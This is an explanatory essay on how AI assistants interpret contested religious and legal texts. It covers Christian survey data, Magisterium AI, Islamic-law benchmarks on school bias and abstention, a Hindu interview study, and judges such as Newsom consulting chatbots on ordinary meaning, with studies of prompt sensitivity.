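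When asked about uncertainty, 42% of pastors and 32% of practising Christians wanted AI to present several interpretations side by side. The next most popular choice was for AI to cite the scholars who disagree among pastors (32%), and a caveat or disclaimer among practising Christians (21%). Daniel Copeland, Barna's vice president of research, says that readers can follow a citation to the scholarship, but learn from a caveat only that a disagreement exists.

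Copeland thinks pastors prefer to see the disagreement because they compare commentaries when they write sermons. They may also have a professional interest, since an assistant that names the correct reading competes with the sermon, while one that lists four readings leaves the congregation with a reason to ask the pastor. The survey can't separate these motives, and a pastor could easily have both.

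In Barna's *AI is Becoming a Spiritual Authority, Even Among Practicing Christians* (2026), 30% of US adults agreed that spiritual advice from AI is as trustworthy as advice from a pastor, as did 34% of practising Christians, 39% of Generation Z and 44% of Millennials. Agreement does not necessarily mean deference to AI, because a person who trusts neither pastors nor AI could also agree. On another question that avoids this problem, 48% of practising Christians said they would trust AI's advice on growing spiritually, while 12% of pastors said the same.

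Of the same practising Christians, 83% said they were concerned about AI misinterpreting scripture, as did 94% of pastors. More practising Christians than pastors (72% to 63%) were concerned about AI replacing spiritual leaders. People often rely on things that worry them, and a chatbot is available at any hour. If a third of practising Christians rate AI's advice as highly as a pastor's, pastors have already lost some of their standing as interpreters, even if most of their congregations still prefer them.

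### A chatbot for Catholic teaching

A church-specific assistant avoids many of these difficulties because its users have already chosen whose answer they want. The best known is Magisterium AI, which the Canadian entrepreneur Matthew Harvey Sanders launched in 2023. USCCB's *Catholic chat bot* recounts that Sanders told a forum that Catholics were asking ChatGPT about doctrine and that his company, Longbeard, wondered whether it could do better. In principle, each response gives the Catholic Church's teaching, with attribution.

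The system's library has grown quickly. In 2024 it held more than 5,700 official Church documents and 2,300 works of theology and philosophy. The Washington Post's *A Catholic AI app promises answers for the faithful. Can it succeed?* (2025) put the total at 27,000 documents and reported Longbeard's claim of up to 100,000 monthly users. By June 2026, ThePrint reported, the library held more than 32,000 texts spanning nearly 2,000 years. That is far too little text to train a modern model from scratch, so Longbeard presumably has a general model search the library.

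"Magisterium" is the Church's word for its authority to teach, but the product belongs to Longbeard, a private company. Longbeard's choice of documents affects what users learn about Church teaching. In a Religion News Service column, the Catholic scholar Phyllis Zagano (2025) objected that the tool doesn't always find the correct teaching, and that its programmers and bots seem to seek out the documents they like and ignore the others.

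Even with a complete library, an AI could still give wrong answers, because official documents carry different weights and later ones can replace earlier ones. A collection covering twenty centuries could include both the 1564 limits on vernacular Bibles and the Second Vatican Council's call for all the faithful to have easy access to scripture. A system that retrieved only the first would quote a genuine document but give the wrong answer. Ang (2025) makes the related argument that a Catholic AI needs a deep grasp of scripture and how to interpret it, as well as a database. Ang first presented this argument at a Rome event on Magisterium AI, where Sanders was a panellist.

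Neither criticism includes an error rate, nor does Longbeard's description of its product as the "World's #1 answer engine for the Catholic Church". Accuracy should be easier to measure for this product than for a general assistant. The Catholic Church has a catechism and an office that rules on doctrine, so theologians could write several hundred questions with agreed answers and count the mistakes. They would also need to include questions the Church hasn't ruled on, where the right response is to say so.

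Sanders wants AI to do more than reference work. In *Catholic AI leader likes new tech's chances to serve evangelization* (Shiner, 2026), he says it could be "one of the greatest vehicles for evangelization in history". *The Catholic tech leader facing the brave new A.I. world* (Clarke, 2026) reports his view that the technology is "absolutely worth the risk". People who open a Catholic app know roughly what they are getting, whereas many users of a general assistant would be outraged if it set out to evangelise.

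Pope Leo XIV is more guarded. On 15 May 2026 he signed *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical, or formal papal letter. The date was the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's letter on the condition of industrial workers, and the Vatican released the new letter ten days later. *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) describes its subject as "safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence". Axios summarises it as warning that AI could erode human judgment, deepen inequality and make war easier. Kalman thinks many people took it as a statement on behalf of humanity, and contrasts it with CEFE-AI's work, which treats religions as interests seeking better representation.

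Because the Church asks its members to accept its bishops' authority on what scripture means, its warning about lost judgment can hardly be about deference itself. The danger more likely lies in deferring to a system that has no office in the Church and is accountable to no bishop, or in asking so readily that people stop thinking a question through first. Both concerns apply to a Catholic chatbot as well as to ChatGPT. Sanders was a guest at the encyclical's launch, according to the introduction to *Matthew Harvey Sanders on 'Magnifica Humanitas'* (Sanders, 2026). A week later he announced Ephrem AI, which he compared to "putting a saint in your pocket". It is due in 2027 and will answer moral and spiritual questions and suggest prayers, readings and saints.

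## AI answers in traditions with several valid schools

Sunni jurists have long accepted that a question of law can have more than one valid answer, and Sunni Muslims have no equivalent of the Catholic Church's office that can declare a reading wrong. Sunnis make up most of the world's Muslims, and Islam is the religion that ChatGPT users ask about most. An assistant that answers with a single ruling may give users one from a school they don't follow.

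### Four schools and a funeral prayer

Islamic law covers worship as well as marriage, contracts and crime. A Muslim who is unsure what it requires can ask a mufti for a fatwa, which takes the asker's circumstances into account. Muftis usually train in one of four Sunni schools, whose followers trace them to jurists of the eighth and ninth centuries. The Hanafi school is strongest in Turkey and South Asia, the Maliki in North and West Africa, the Shafi'i in Indonesia and Malaysia, and the Hanbali in Saudi Arabia. Jurists in all four rely on the Quran and on hadith, reports of what Muhammad said and did, but derive rules from them by different methods. They accept the other schools as valid, even where they think their own school's ruling is better.

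Sunni schools of law disagree about whether Muslims can hold a funeral prayer for someone whose body is elsewhere. *Sacred or Synthetic?* (Atif, Askarbekuly and colleagues, 2025) uses this disagreement as an example. When the Najashi, the king who had sheltered Muslim refugees in Abyssinia, died there, Muhammad led a funeral prayer for him in Medina. Shafi'i and Hanbali jurists prescribe the prayer because two authentic hadiths report it, and they say that anyone who thinks it was a special privilege of the Prophet needs evidence. Hanafi and Maliki jurists do not prescribe it because they hold that it was such a privilege.

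Both sides agree on what happened but disagree about whether it set a precedent, so even a model that had memorized every hadith would have no neutral way to choose between them. Suppose a man in Marseille asks an assistant whether he can hold the funeral prayer for his grandmother, who has died in Algeria. If the assistant just says yes, it gives him the ruling of two schools, but most Algerians are Maliki, and the Maliki school doesn't allow it. The assistant could set out both positions in two sentences or ask which school he follows.

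### Finding a model's default school

*IslamicMMLU* (Abdelaal, Al Haffar and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on 10,013 multiple-choice questions in Arabic: 2,013 on the Quran, 4,000 on hadith and 4,000 on law. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did best, averaging 93.8% across the three subjects, and the much older GPT-3.5-turbo did worst, with 39.8%. Guessing would score 25%. Gemini 3 Flash scored lowest on law, at 89.1%. The researchers ran the tests between December 2025 and March 2026, and companies have released stronger models since.

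Most of the law questions have one right answer, such as what Shafi'i jurists say about praying in a group. The other 800 name no school, and each of their four options is a different school's ruling. In one, a woman who has been married before wants to marry without a guardian, and only the Hanafi option allows it. No option is wrong, but a model's choices across all 800 questions show which school it favors. A model that favored none would choose each school about 200 times.

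Gemini 3 Flash came very close to that. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 chose the Hanbali ruling 35.6% of the time. The models that specialise in Arabic leaned towards Hanafi rulings, choosing them 32–33% of the time. Abdelaal and colleagues suggest that this reflects training data from the Gulf, where they say Hanafi law predominates. They give no source for that claim, which is probably wrong, since Saudi Arabia and Qatar are mainly Hanbali and the Maliki school has deep roots in Kuwait and the Emirates. Atif and colleagues more plausibly attribute a similar pattern in GPT-4o to the web having more material from the Hanafi school than from any other.

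The test has two weaknesses. In the marriage question, three of the options reach the same result in slightly different words, so a model that favours the majority view has to choose among them almost arbitrarily. The instructions also told the models to reply with a single letter, so they could not say that the schools disagree. The test therefore shows what a model does when it has to give a verdict, but the same model might set out all four positions for a real user.

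A model that splits its rulings evenly among the four schools can still serve users poorly. If it gives one ruling without naming the school, a Maliki user would get the Maliki ruling only a quarter of the time. Naming the school would help that user more than an even split would.

### A statistical result that doesn't fit

Abdelaal and colleagues report that only one model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, had a statistically significant preference after they corrected for testing 26 models. This is hard to reconcile with GPT-5.1's 35.6%.

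They used a chi-squared test, which measures how far a set of counts is from what chance would predict. The test squares the difference between the actual and expected counts for each school, divides it by the expected count, and adds up the four results. GPT-5.1's share comes to 285 Hanbali answers out of 800. That leaves 515 answers for the other three schools, and the chi-squared total is lowest if those are split evenly.

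| School | Expected | Actual | Difference | Difference squared, divided by 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanbali | 200 | 285 | +85 | 36.1 |
| Hanafi | 200 | 171.7 | −28.3 | 4.0 |
| Maliki | 200 | 171.7 | −28.3 | 4.0 |
| Shafi'i | 200 | 171.7 | −28.3 | 4.0 |
| Total | 800 | 800 | 0 | About 48 |

Any other division of the 515 would give a higher score, so GPT-5.1's score must be at least 48. With 26 models, the usual one-in-twenty threshold would flag one or two by chance, so the researchers used a stricter threshold of about 14.9. GPT-5.1 is far above it. The Arabic models are also above it, since a share of 32% gives a score of at least 21.

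Claude Opus 4.5 scored 16.06, which is possible with 800 answers only if no school received more than about 31% of its choices. In the paper, a lean of 31% or less therefore counts as significant, while one of 35.6% counts as possible chance.

The score falls in proportion to the number of answers, so the paper's claim could be true if the researchers counted fewer than about 250 answers from GPT-5.1. The model may have returned many unusable replies, but the paper doesn't report that. If they counted more, one of the paper's figures is wrong. If the percentages are right, several models have a real default school, not just one. The paper also found that more accurate models tended to be more balanced, but GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 both scored at least 86% overall. A lean of this size affects perhaps one answer in ten, which matters little to a single user but could add up across millions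 of users.

### Why jurists honour "I don't know"

Atif and colleagues quote a jurists' proverb that whoever says "I don't know" has gathered half of knowledge. Later jurists admired Malik, the founder of the Maliki school, for answering "I don't know" to 32 of the 48 questions people asked him one day.

In a fatwa, a mufti tells believers what God requires of them, and they may rely on it when they pray, marry or divorce. A mufti who guesses therefore risks misleading them about God's law. According to a well-known hadith, a jurist who tries hard to find the right answer earns a reward even if he gets it wrong, but guessing doesn't involve that effort.

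Atif and colleagues tested whether models would abstain in the same way. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. Their dataset, FiqhQA, has 120 questions on worship and family life, with an answer for each of the four schools in both Arabic and English, or 960 answers in all. GPT-4o was the most accurate model in English, with 46% of its answers fully correct. In Arabic, 28% of its answers were fully correct, although the questions came from an Arabic encyclopedia.

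The abstention test used 48 questions in each language. The basic prompt told the model to say "I don't know" if it had the slightest doubt, "or you will go to jail". A strict version added that the user would be imprisoned and fined for any mistake. Fanar is an Arabic-focused model from Qatar.

| Model | Language and prompt | Abstained | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | English, basic | 0% | 56% | 45% |
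| Gemini 2.0 Flash | English, basic | 20% | 45% | 40% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Arabic, basic | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| Fanar | English, strict | 4% | 42% | 54% |
| GPT-4o | Arabic, strict | 38% | About 32% | 30% |

These figures are rough, because some rows don't add up to 100% and, with 48 questions, a single answer is worth two percentage points. They still show a clear trade-off. Without the warning, Gemini got 26% of the full set of Arabic questions completely right and 23% completely wrong. With it, Gemini gave hardly any wrong answers but lost about two-thirds of its right ones. That is worthwhile if the user then asks a mufti, but not if they have nobody else to ask.

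Gemini also abstained on 90% of the questions in Arabic and 20% of the same questions in English. Its lower accuracy in Arabic justifies some extra caution, but not that much. Malik presumably knew which 32 questions he couldn't answer, while Gemini's abstentions seem to have depended largely on the language.

### Seven schools, and models that rarely abstain

*IslamicLegalBench* (Elmahjub, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 718 questions drawn from 38 legal texts. Besides the four Sunni schools, it covered two Shia schools, the Twelver and the Zaydi, and the Zahiri school, which keeps to the literal wording of the sources and has few followers today. GPT-5 did best, with 68% of its answers fully correct, and declined only one question. Claude Sonnet 4.5 abstained most often, but on fewer than 4% of questions.

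The models were better at explaining the law than at stating it exactly. When given worked examples first, GPT-5 correctly answered 78% of the questions about the reason for a ruling, but only 47% of those requiring a list of legal conditions. This is dangerous because a good explanation makes an invented condition more believable.

Some questions contained a deliberate mistake. One said that Abu Hanifa, the founder of the Hanafi school, required a contract for future delivery to state eight things, when he actually required six. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick accepted the number and listed eight. Of 51 such questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each accepted the mistake in four, while OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B accepted it in 44. According to the paper's summary, six of the nine models accepted more than 40% of the false premises, but its table shows five.

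The 68% also needs some care because it is a plain average of scores on 13 tasks, so a task with five questions counts as much as one with 267. The five-question task is about combining the views of different schools, but the paper's example compares Abu Hanifa with his student Abu Yusuf, who belonged to the same school. The benchmark therefore provides very little evidence on how models handle disagreements between the seven schools it draws on.

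The models also had to answer from memory, even when a question concerned a particular page of a medieval book. A system that can search a library should do better, but perhaps not by much on law, because finding a verse often isn't enough to work out what a school concludes from it. In Abdelaal and colleagues' tests, a version of Fanar with an Islamic search system scored 94% on the Quran, compared with 57% for the ordinary version. On law, the search version scored 77% and the ordinary one 75%.

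### Who builds Islamic assistants

Companies, volunteers and governments have all built chatbots for Muslims. *Islamic Chatbots in the Age of Large Language Models* (Ahmad, 2026) compares 17 of them. Ask AiDeen, part of the popular prayer app Muslim Pro, cites the Quran and hadith but doesn't disclose which model it uses. SheikhGPT plays the part of a scholar and gives little information about its sources. WisQu answers from Shia law. Ansari Chat, whose code is public, offers several scholarly views on a question.

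Ahmad worries mainly that most of these systems give one fluent answer. A mufti would normally say whether a ruling is certain, disputed or based on a weak hadith. A chatbot can state all three kinds of ruling, along with things it has made up, in the same confident tone.

Gulf governments have tried to keep their own scholars involved. Dubai's religious affairs department launched Virtual Ifta, a chat service that answered a fixed set of common questions. *Chat GPMufti*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the government dropped the programme within two years, but Ahmad writes that the department and the UAE Fatwa Council have since expanded their chatbot fatwas. Both accounts could be true if a newer service replaced the first.

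Saudi Arabia has put robots in the Grand Mosque in Mecca to answer pilgrims' questions. According to Elmahjub and colleagues, the robots use only fatwas that scholars have already approved, and they connect the pilgrim to a live scholar when those fatwas don't cover a question. Referring the question to a scholar is a sensible way to abstain, because the pilgrim still gets an answer. But it is expensive, and a company with hundreds of millions of users would struggle to find enough scholars.

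### How official bodies have responded

A believer who often asks AI applications for religious rulings asked Egypt's Dar al-Ifta, the state body that issues fatwas, whether this is allowed (*Using AI applications to obtain fatwas*). In January 2026, the body forbade relying "independently or entirely" on AI to interpret the Quran because this would expose the Quran to conjecture and error, according to Aaj TV's *Egypt’s Fatwa Authority rules AI-based Quran interpretation impermissible* (2026). The wording seems to leave room for using AI alongside a scholar or a printed commentary.

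Mustafa Abdel Karim, who sits on the Grand Mufti's advisory committee, made a similar distinction on Egyptian television that July. He called ChatGPT an important advance and a useful research aid, but no substitute for scholars, according to فيتو's Arabic news report *عالم أزهري يحذر من خطورة استخدام الذكاء الاصطناعي في الإفتاء* (2026). He argued that people should no more trust an amateur with religion than with medicine, and that a fatwa needs a jurist who understands both the text and the situation.

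The Grand Mufti, Nazir ‘Ayyad, is not hostile to AI. In *Resolving Family Issues*, he imagines a teenager asking whether the Prophet would use AI if he were alive today, and replies that the Prophet taught Muslims to use the tools available to them for human well-being. According to CSIS, Dar al-Ifta planned its own AI-enhanced fatwa system in 2020. In August 2025, its research arm proposed ethical guidelines for muftis who use AI (Egyptian Gazette, *GFI study proposes ethical guidelines for AI use in fatwa issuance*, 2025).

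The scholars' council of Nahdlatul Ulama, Indonesia's largest Muslim organisation, has barred chatbots from issuing fatwas because they lack a mufti's wisdom and intuition, according to Elmahjub and colleagues. They also report that Malaysian scholars want AI systems either to name the school they follow or to give answers from several sources. *The Shariah Rulings on the Use of AI in Issuing Fatwas*, guidance from the Malaysian university UMK, accepts AI as support for research but says it must never take over a mufti's authority.

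The Malaysian request to name the school is partly practical. In Malaysia, a fatwa binds the Muslims of a state once the government publishes it in the official gazette, and muftis ordinarily have to follow Shafi'i views. A Malaysian who acts on an unlabelled Hanbali ruling could therefore unknowingly break a local rule.

These bodies have an interest in the outcome, as pastors do, but their arguments still deserve an answer. The argument from accuracy is getting weaker as models improve. The argument about understanding the asker's situation is stronger, but an assistant can ask follow-up questions, and Atif and colleagues say a competent system would have to. Accountability is the hardest to replace because, as Ahmad points out, responsibility for a chatbot's ruling is spread among developers, institutions and the people who chose the data.

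States may also find chatbots harder to control than clerics, since a ruling from Cairo binds neither OpenAI nor its users. In the Middle East Forum opinion piece *Who Controls the Fatwa in the AI Age?*, postgraduate student Mohammad Taha Ali argues that Middle Eastern governments closely regulate mosques and muftis, but that an AI company abroad can decide which scholar's answer a believer sees first. Ali gives no figures for how often this happens.

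### Hinduism, where nobody can list the options

Abdelaal and colleagues could write four options for each question because Sunni jurists agree on which schools are valid. Hindus have no such agreed list, and they differ over philosophy, which gods and texts to put first, and regional saints and customs.

For *Generative AI Alignment with Hinduism's Theological Plurality and Sacred Representation*, Das, Kundu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 Hindus in Bangladesh about their use of AI. Several valued the access it gave them. One man said caste rules barred him from touching certain scriptures because he wasn't a Brahmin, a member of the priestly caste. He used AI as "a loophole" that let him learn what the books said without handling them. In 1543, England's Parliament also tried to restrict access to scripture by social rank.

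The interviewees often learned one version of Hinduism this way. A 35-year-old man found that the answers resembled the Puranas, texts full of stories about gods with human forms and personalities. The answers rarely reflected Advaita, a philosophy in which ultimate reality is formless and the self is not separate from it. A woman who asked ChatGPT about Ramthakur, a Bengali saint, got an answer about the god Rama. Another man asked about caste and got the answer that it depends on a person's qualities and duties, which is not how people experience it in Bangladesh.

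Das and colleagues call the underlying problem "interpretive closure", where the system settles on one reading and hides that others exist. One interviewee described it in translations from Sanskrit, where a word can have several layers of meaning but AI often "chooses one interpretation and presents it as definitive".

Hindu philosophers disagree about how to read the phrase *tat tvam asi* in the Chandogya Upanishad, one of the oldest Hindu scriptures. Most translators render it as "you are that", which Advaita philosophers take to mean that the self and ultimate reality are one. Madhva, a thirteenth-century philosopher who held that the two are forever distinct, divided the Sanskrit syllables differently and read "you are not that". An AI assistant that gives only the usual translation takes a side in a central dispute in Hindu philosophy, and a reader who doesn't know Sanskrit would not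 notice.

The study is small, and Das and colleagues say its findings aren't meant to generalise. Interviewees described their impressions of various systems over almost two years, and nobody put a fixed set of questions to the models. The study therefore can't show how often assistants favour one tradition, as the 800 questions on Islamic law can. A similar set of questions would be difficult to write for Hinduism, because the researchers would first have to decide which traditions to include.

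Das and colleagues recommend that an assistant surveying Hindu views should say when a question is contested, name the tradition behind each answer, and keep scripture separate from later commentary and popular belief. Some of their interviewees had little training in scripture and wouldn't have known to ask for an Advaita reading. If the assistant names the tradition without being asked, they can at least see that there are others to ask about.

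## AI interpretation of law in and out of court

Judges have to choose between readings of a text by the end of a case, for example to decide whether an insurer pays, whereas Hindu philosophers have disagreed about *tat tvam asi* for centuries without having to settle the matter. Since 2023, a few judges around the world have tried asking chatbots to help them choose.

### Ordinary meaning

American courts usually begin with a text's ordinary meaning, which is what an ordinary reader would take its words to mean. This may differ from what a specialist or the drafter had in mind. Textualists, whose approach Justice Antonin Scalia championed, rely almost entirely on ordinary meaning. *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation?* (Waldon, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reports that the US Supreme Court now applies textualism in virtually every case about a statute. Supporters of textualism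 argue that people can only obey laws they can understand, and that a judge bound by a text's public meaning has less room to impose personal preferences.

The test can be hard to apply. *Against AI Jurisprudence* (Pruss and Allen, 2025) uses the classic example of a sign that reads "no vehicles in the park". The sign plainly bans cars, but perhaps not bicycles, ambulances or strollers. One dictionary defines a vehicle as a means of carrying or transporting something, which would include a stroller, but few people in a park would call a stroller a vehicle.

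If ordinary meaning is a fact about how people understand words, judges need evidence of it. Their own intuition is a poor guide, because people tend to overestimate how many others share their reading of a legal text. Judges who use dictionaries can pick a convenient definition. In 2022 a federal judge in Florida struck down a mask rule for public transport, reasoning partly that "sanitation" ordinarily means cleaning things, not keeping them clean. Scholars who ran their own analyses of the word concluded the opposite.

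Some judges have turned to corpus linguistics, which counts how people use a word across a large collection of texts. Chief Justice John Roberts suggested during one hearing that the most useful method would be polling a hundred ordinary speakers of English. A chatbot answers in seconds, without the time and expense of a poll.

### The trampoline and the cashier

James Snell installed an in-ground trampoline for a family, and a girl later hurt her face, allegedly on its wooden surround. Snell's liability insurance covered "landscaping", but the insurer said installing a trampoline wasn't landscaping. The case reached a federal appeals court in 2024. Judge Kevin Newsom, a textualist, spent "hours and hours (and hours)" on the word "landscaping" before having a clerk ask ChatGPT about it.

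ChatGPT defined landscaping as altering the visible features of an area of land for aesthetic or practical purposes, such as by planting or by adding paths, fences or water features. Newsom then asked whether installing an in-ground trampoline was landscaping, and ChatGPT answered that it "can be considered a part of landscaping". Google's Bard gave a similar definition but was more equivocal about the trampoline. Newsom had thought using chatbots in this way was "positively ludicrous", but now called himself "a pretty firm 'maybe'".

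Newsom concluded that chatbots are best used like dictionaries, to learn how people use a word, and not to apply the word to the facts of a case. But his question about the trampoline asked for the word to be applied to the facts. The answer did not affect the outcome for Snell. He lost because he had said on his insurance application that he did no work on playground or recreational equipment, and Alabama law made the application part of the contract.

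A few months later, Newsom consulted AI models again in *United States v. Deleon*. Joseph Deleon had pointed a gun at a cashier, taken the money and left, all in about a minute and without touching the cashier. Federal sentencing guidelines recommend a longer sentence if a robber "physically restrained" someone. Newsom asked ChatGPT for the phrase's ordinary meaning, then asked Claude twice and got two slightly different answers. The difference worried him, so he put the question to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini ten times each. The thirty answers varied in wording, but nearly all described bodily force or a physical object such as handcuffs.

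That reading favoured Deleon, but Newsom and the other judges were bound by the same court's earlier decisions, which held that a robber could restrain someone without contact. Newsom concluded that chatbots could play a "valuable auxiliary role" alongside dictionaries and other tools. In both cases, the chatbots' answers favoured the losing side.

Another judge, Joshua Deahl of the District of Columbia's highest court, used a chatbot for a different purpose in 2025. He dissented when his colleagues overturned a woman's conviction for leaving a dog in a hot car. He asked ChatGPT whether being left there would harm the dog and treated its clear "yes" as some evidence that the danger is common knowledge.

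### The case for asking

Newsom mainly argues that models learn from a wider range of writing than any dictionary editor reads, from novels and dissertations to gossip sites and comment threads. Asking a chatbot is also cheap, so a party who cannot afford a survey or a linguistics expert can put the same question to the same chatbot as the judge. If the judge publishes the exact questions and answers, the losing side can check them, whereas judges rarely explain why they chose one dictionary over another. Newsom thinks this would leave judges less room to pick a source because it supports the result they want.

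The law professors Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman, whose article *Generative Interpretation* (2024) influenced Newsom, make a similar case for contracts. They think models are already good enough for many disputes in which courts now use slower and more expensive methods. The parties to a contract could agree in advance on a model, which would let them predict how a court would read a clause and perhaps avoid a lawsuit.

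Pruss and Allen describe experiments in which researchers used models to estimate whether people would count things like buses, bicycles and ambulances as vehicles. The models' estimates correlated significantly with a survey of 2,800 English speakers. An imperfect model can still be useful here, since the alternative is often one judge's intuition and a choice of dictionaries.

### What a chatbot's answer is evidence of

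Waldon and colleagues, four linguists and a law professor, think Newsom misunderstood where the answers come from. A model can use "landscaping" fluently because it has absorbed a great deal about how people use the word. But when asked what the word means, it produces the kind of text that people write when they discuss words, drawing on dictionaries, textbooks and language forums, rather than searching those examples of use and summarising them. Some of that material is wrong. In one forum post, someone advises learners to use "any" only before singular nouns, which would rule out "I have not eaten any blueberries".

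A 2023 experiment by Jennifer Hu and Roger Levy showed that a language model's answers to direct questions can contradict the probabilities it assigns to text. Models generally gave a higher probability to a grammatical sentence, such as "Every child has studied", than to an ungrammatical version of it, but their answers could differ when the researchers asked directly whether a sentence was good English. A model might therefore assign a very low probability to the phrase "landscaping work such as installing recreational equipment" and still answer that a trampoline counts as landscaping.

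A definition may also partly reflect the views of the people who rated answers during the model's training. In a public set of ratings from the chipmaker Nvidia, raters gave the second-highest mark for helpfulness to an answer that listed "ring", "wing", "king" and "stung" as words that rhyme with "flung".

These are a few bad examples from very large collections, and Waldon and colleagues don't estimate how common such errors are. Dictionaries also contain what people say about words. A chatbot's definition could still be useful evidence if it reliably matched what ordinary readers think, and researchers can test whether it does.

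### Small changes, different answers

Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (2026) argue in *Generative Misinterpretation* that any such method has to close two gaps. It closes the reliability gap if it gives the same result when irrelevant details change, and the epistemic gap if that result measures what the judge wants to know. For example, a survey that asks breakfast-cereal buyers how hot the sun is could give perfectly repeatable results without measuring the sun's temperature.

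Grimmelmann and colleagues tested reliability on Arbel and Hoffman's own examples. In one, a Florida couple's prenuptial agreement measured the length of the marriage up to the date one spouse filed for divorce. The wife had filed, withdrawn the petition and filed again several years later, and millions of dollars depended on which date counted. Arbel and Hoffman had found that an OpenAI model assigned a 94.72% probability to the word "second" and 0.68% to "first" when it answered. OpenAI then retired that model, and Grimmelmann and colleagues found that on its replacement "first" was more than twice as likely as "second".

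The model also assigns the probability to a word in a particular sentence, not to a legal conclusion. When GPT-3.5 began its answer with "the", "first" was twice as likely as "second" to come before "filing", but when it began with "the date of the", "second" was five times as likely as "first".

In another test, Arbel and Hoffman examined the Hurricane Katrina dispute over whether "flood" includes water from failed levees. They used vectors, the lists of numbers that models use to represent words and passages. A vector works like a set of coordinates, and passages with related meanings tend to have vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors therefore measures their similarity. It is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

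Arbel and Hoffman used ten models to measure how close the insurance clause was in meaning to various natural and man-made causes of flooding. If "flood" meant only natural floods, the natural causes should have been closer, but neither kind was consistently closer. They took this as inexpensive, objective support for the appeals court's view that a flood can have an unnatural cause.

Grimmelmann and colleagues repeated the analysis with the same models and data but changed the reference point for measuring the angles and the method of putting the ten models' scores on one scale. A simpler scale weakened the result. A different reference point made the analysis fail Arbel and Hoffman's own quality check, which used unrelated terms. Changing both reversed the conclusion by separating the natural causes from the man-made ones. Arbel and Hoffman's choices on both points were reasonable, but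 they appeared only in the computer code, which few judges would think to check.

*Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these experiments. The researchers asked 15 models whether the policy covered the loss in 138 scenarios based on real insurance contracts, wording each question in nine ways. The table shows how much small changes mattered across the three studies.

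| Question | Model | What changed | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a trampoline landscaping? (Waldon and colleagues) | Ministral 8B | Added "If not, what would you call it?" | "Can be" became "not typically" |
| Is a trampoline landscaping? (Grimmelmann and colleagues) | GPT-3.5 | Repeated Newsom's two questions | "Not typically", the opposite of Newsom's answer |
| Which divorce filing counts? (Grimmelmann and colleagues) | GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Sonnet | Swapped the order of two options | Option A at least 91% likely either way |
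| Which divorce filing counts? (Grimmelmann and colleagues) | GPT-4o | Swapped the spouses' names | Chance of an immediate "second" rose from 24% to 47% |
| Does the policy cover the loss? (Purushothama and colleagues) | Llama 70B | Asked for agreement that it does not, instead of that it does | Share of "covered" verdicts moved by about 45 percentage points |

Only nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario in the insurance study produced the same verdict for all nine wordings. That figure makes the models look worse than they were, because one wording asked whether the model disagreed that the customer was not covered, which would confuse many people. OpenAI's GPT-4 gave the same verdict for at least seven of the nine wordings in 125 of the 138 scenarios. Several small models performed very poorly, and three of them gave the same verdict in every scenario for the plainest wording.

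Purushothama and colleagues also had answers from more than 1,300 Americans, about 30 for each scenario. GPT-4's probabilities predicted the majority's view 83% of the time, but this figure is inflated because the researchers used the human answers to set the cut-off between "covered" and "not covered". Always predicting "covered" would have been right 61% of the time. In one scenario, an artist fills a bathtub with paint, the tub cracks, and the paint damages the walls. GPT-4 gave a high probability that a clause about escaping water covered the damage, but only 17% of people agreed.

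An error rate of one in six is too high for a tool that might decide a case. It is less clear whether judges would make fewer errors, because no judges answered the same 138 questions.

### Whether a careful judge could avoid the problem

Asking a model the same question repeatedly helps with random variation in its answers. The legal scholars Thomas Lee and Jesse Egbert put Newsom's trampoline question to ChatGPT a hundred times. They got 68 clear yeses, 18 answers that it could be landscaping but not in the traditional sense, and 14 that it depended on certain conditions. Anyone who asked once had about a one-in-three chance of getting something other than the most common answer. Lee and Egbert point out that a hundred replies from one model are more like one person answering the same question a hundred times than a poll of a hundred people.

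Asking a model the same question repeatedly doesn't solve the problem that its answer can depend on the wording. A judge could, even without noticing, settle on the wording that gives a preferred answer, which Waldon and colleagues call "prompt shopping", by analogy with dictionary shopping. They recommend that judges use several models and wordings, publish the settings, and prefer models with public weights, because a company can change or withdraw its own model before an appeal, as the prenuptial example shows. They also think chatbots are better used to produce arguments on both sides, which the judge then checks.

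Their own demonstration was limited to one small model and one random starting point, and they present it as a proof of concept. The added words "If not, what would you call it?" might nudge a person too. Most of the other models in the table date from 2022 to 2024 and are far weaker than the models people use now.

Newer tests show somewhat better results. *Speaking of Language* (2026), which covers further work by members of the same group, reports that leading chatbots are less sensitive to wording than small models and agree with people to some extent. They still sometimes give an implausible answer when they have to say yes or no. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (October 2026), researchers compared models with three human readers on questions about court opinions and dissents. The models were allowed to answer "hard to say", and they became less certain as the readers disagreed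 more. When the models' answers differed from the readers', they seemed mostly to be noncommittal rather than opposite. This is encouraging because reasonable readers often disagree about the cases that reach an appeals court, and a tool for interpreting law should show that.

### A question that usage may not answer

Even a model that predicted public opinion perfectly might not help. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) observes that asking a model what "landscaping" means assumes that there is one correct answer and that the model can supply it. Most critics have disputed that the model can supply the answer. Pruss and Allen accept for the sake of argument that a model could match what ordinary people think, but dispute that there is only one correct answer.

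Some critics of using AI to interpret law argue that applying a legal word always involves a judgment about what the law ought to do. If a park bans vehicles, whether an ambulance may enter depends partly on the reason for the ban, so counting how people use "vehicle" can't settle the question. A judge who cites a chatbot still chooses which words to ask about, how much context to give and how to treat a split answer. The critics call the chatbot's objectivity a false promise because they think it makes these choices look like measurement.

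They also deny that matching popular opinion would make a ruling more democratic. The park example shows why. Voters elect the council that passes the ban and can vote its members out, but nobody elected the people whose writing trained the model, and most of them had never heard of the park.

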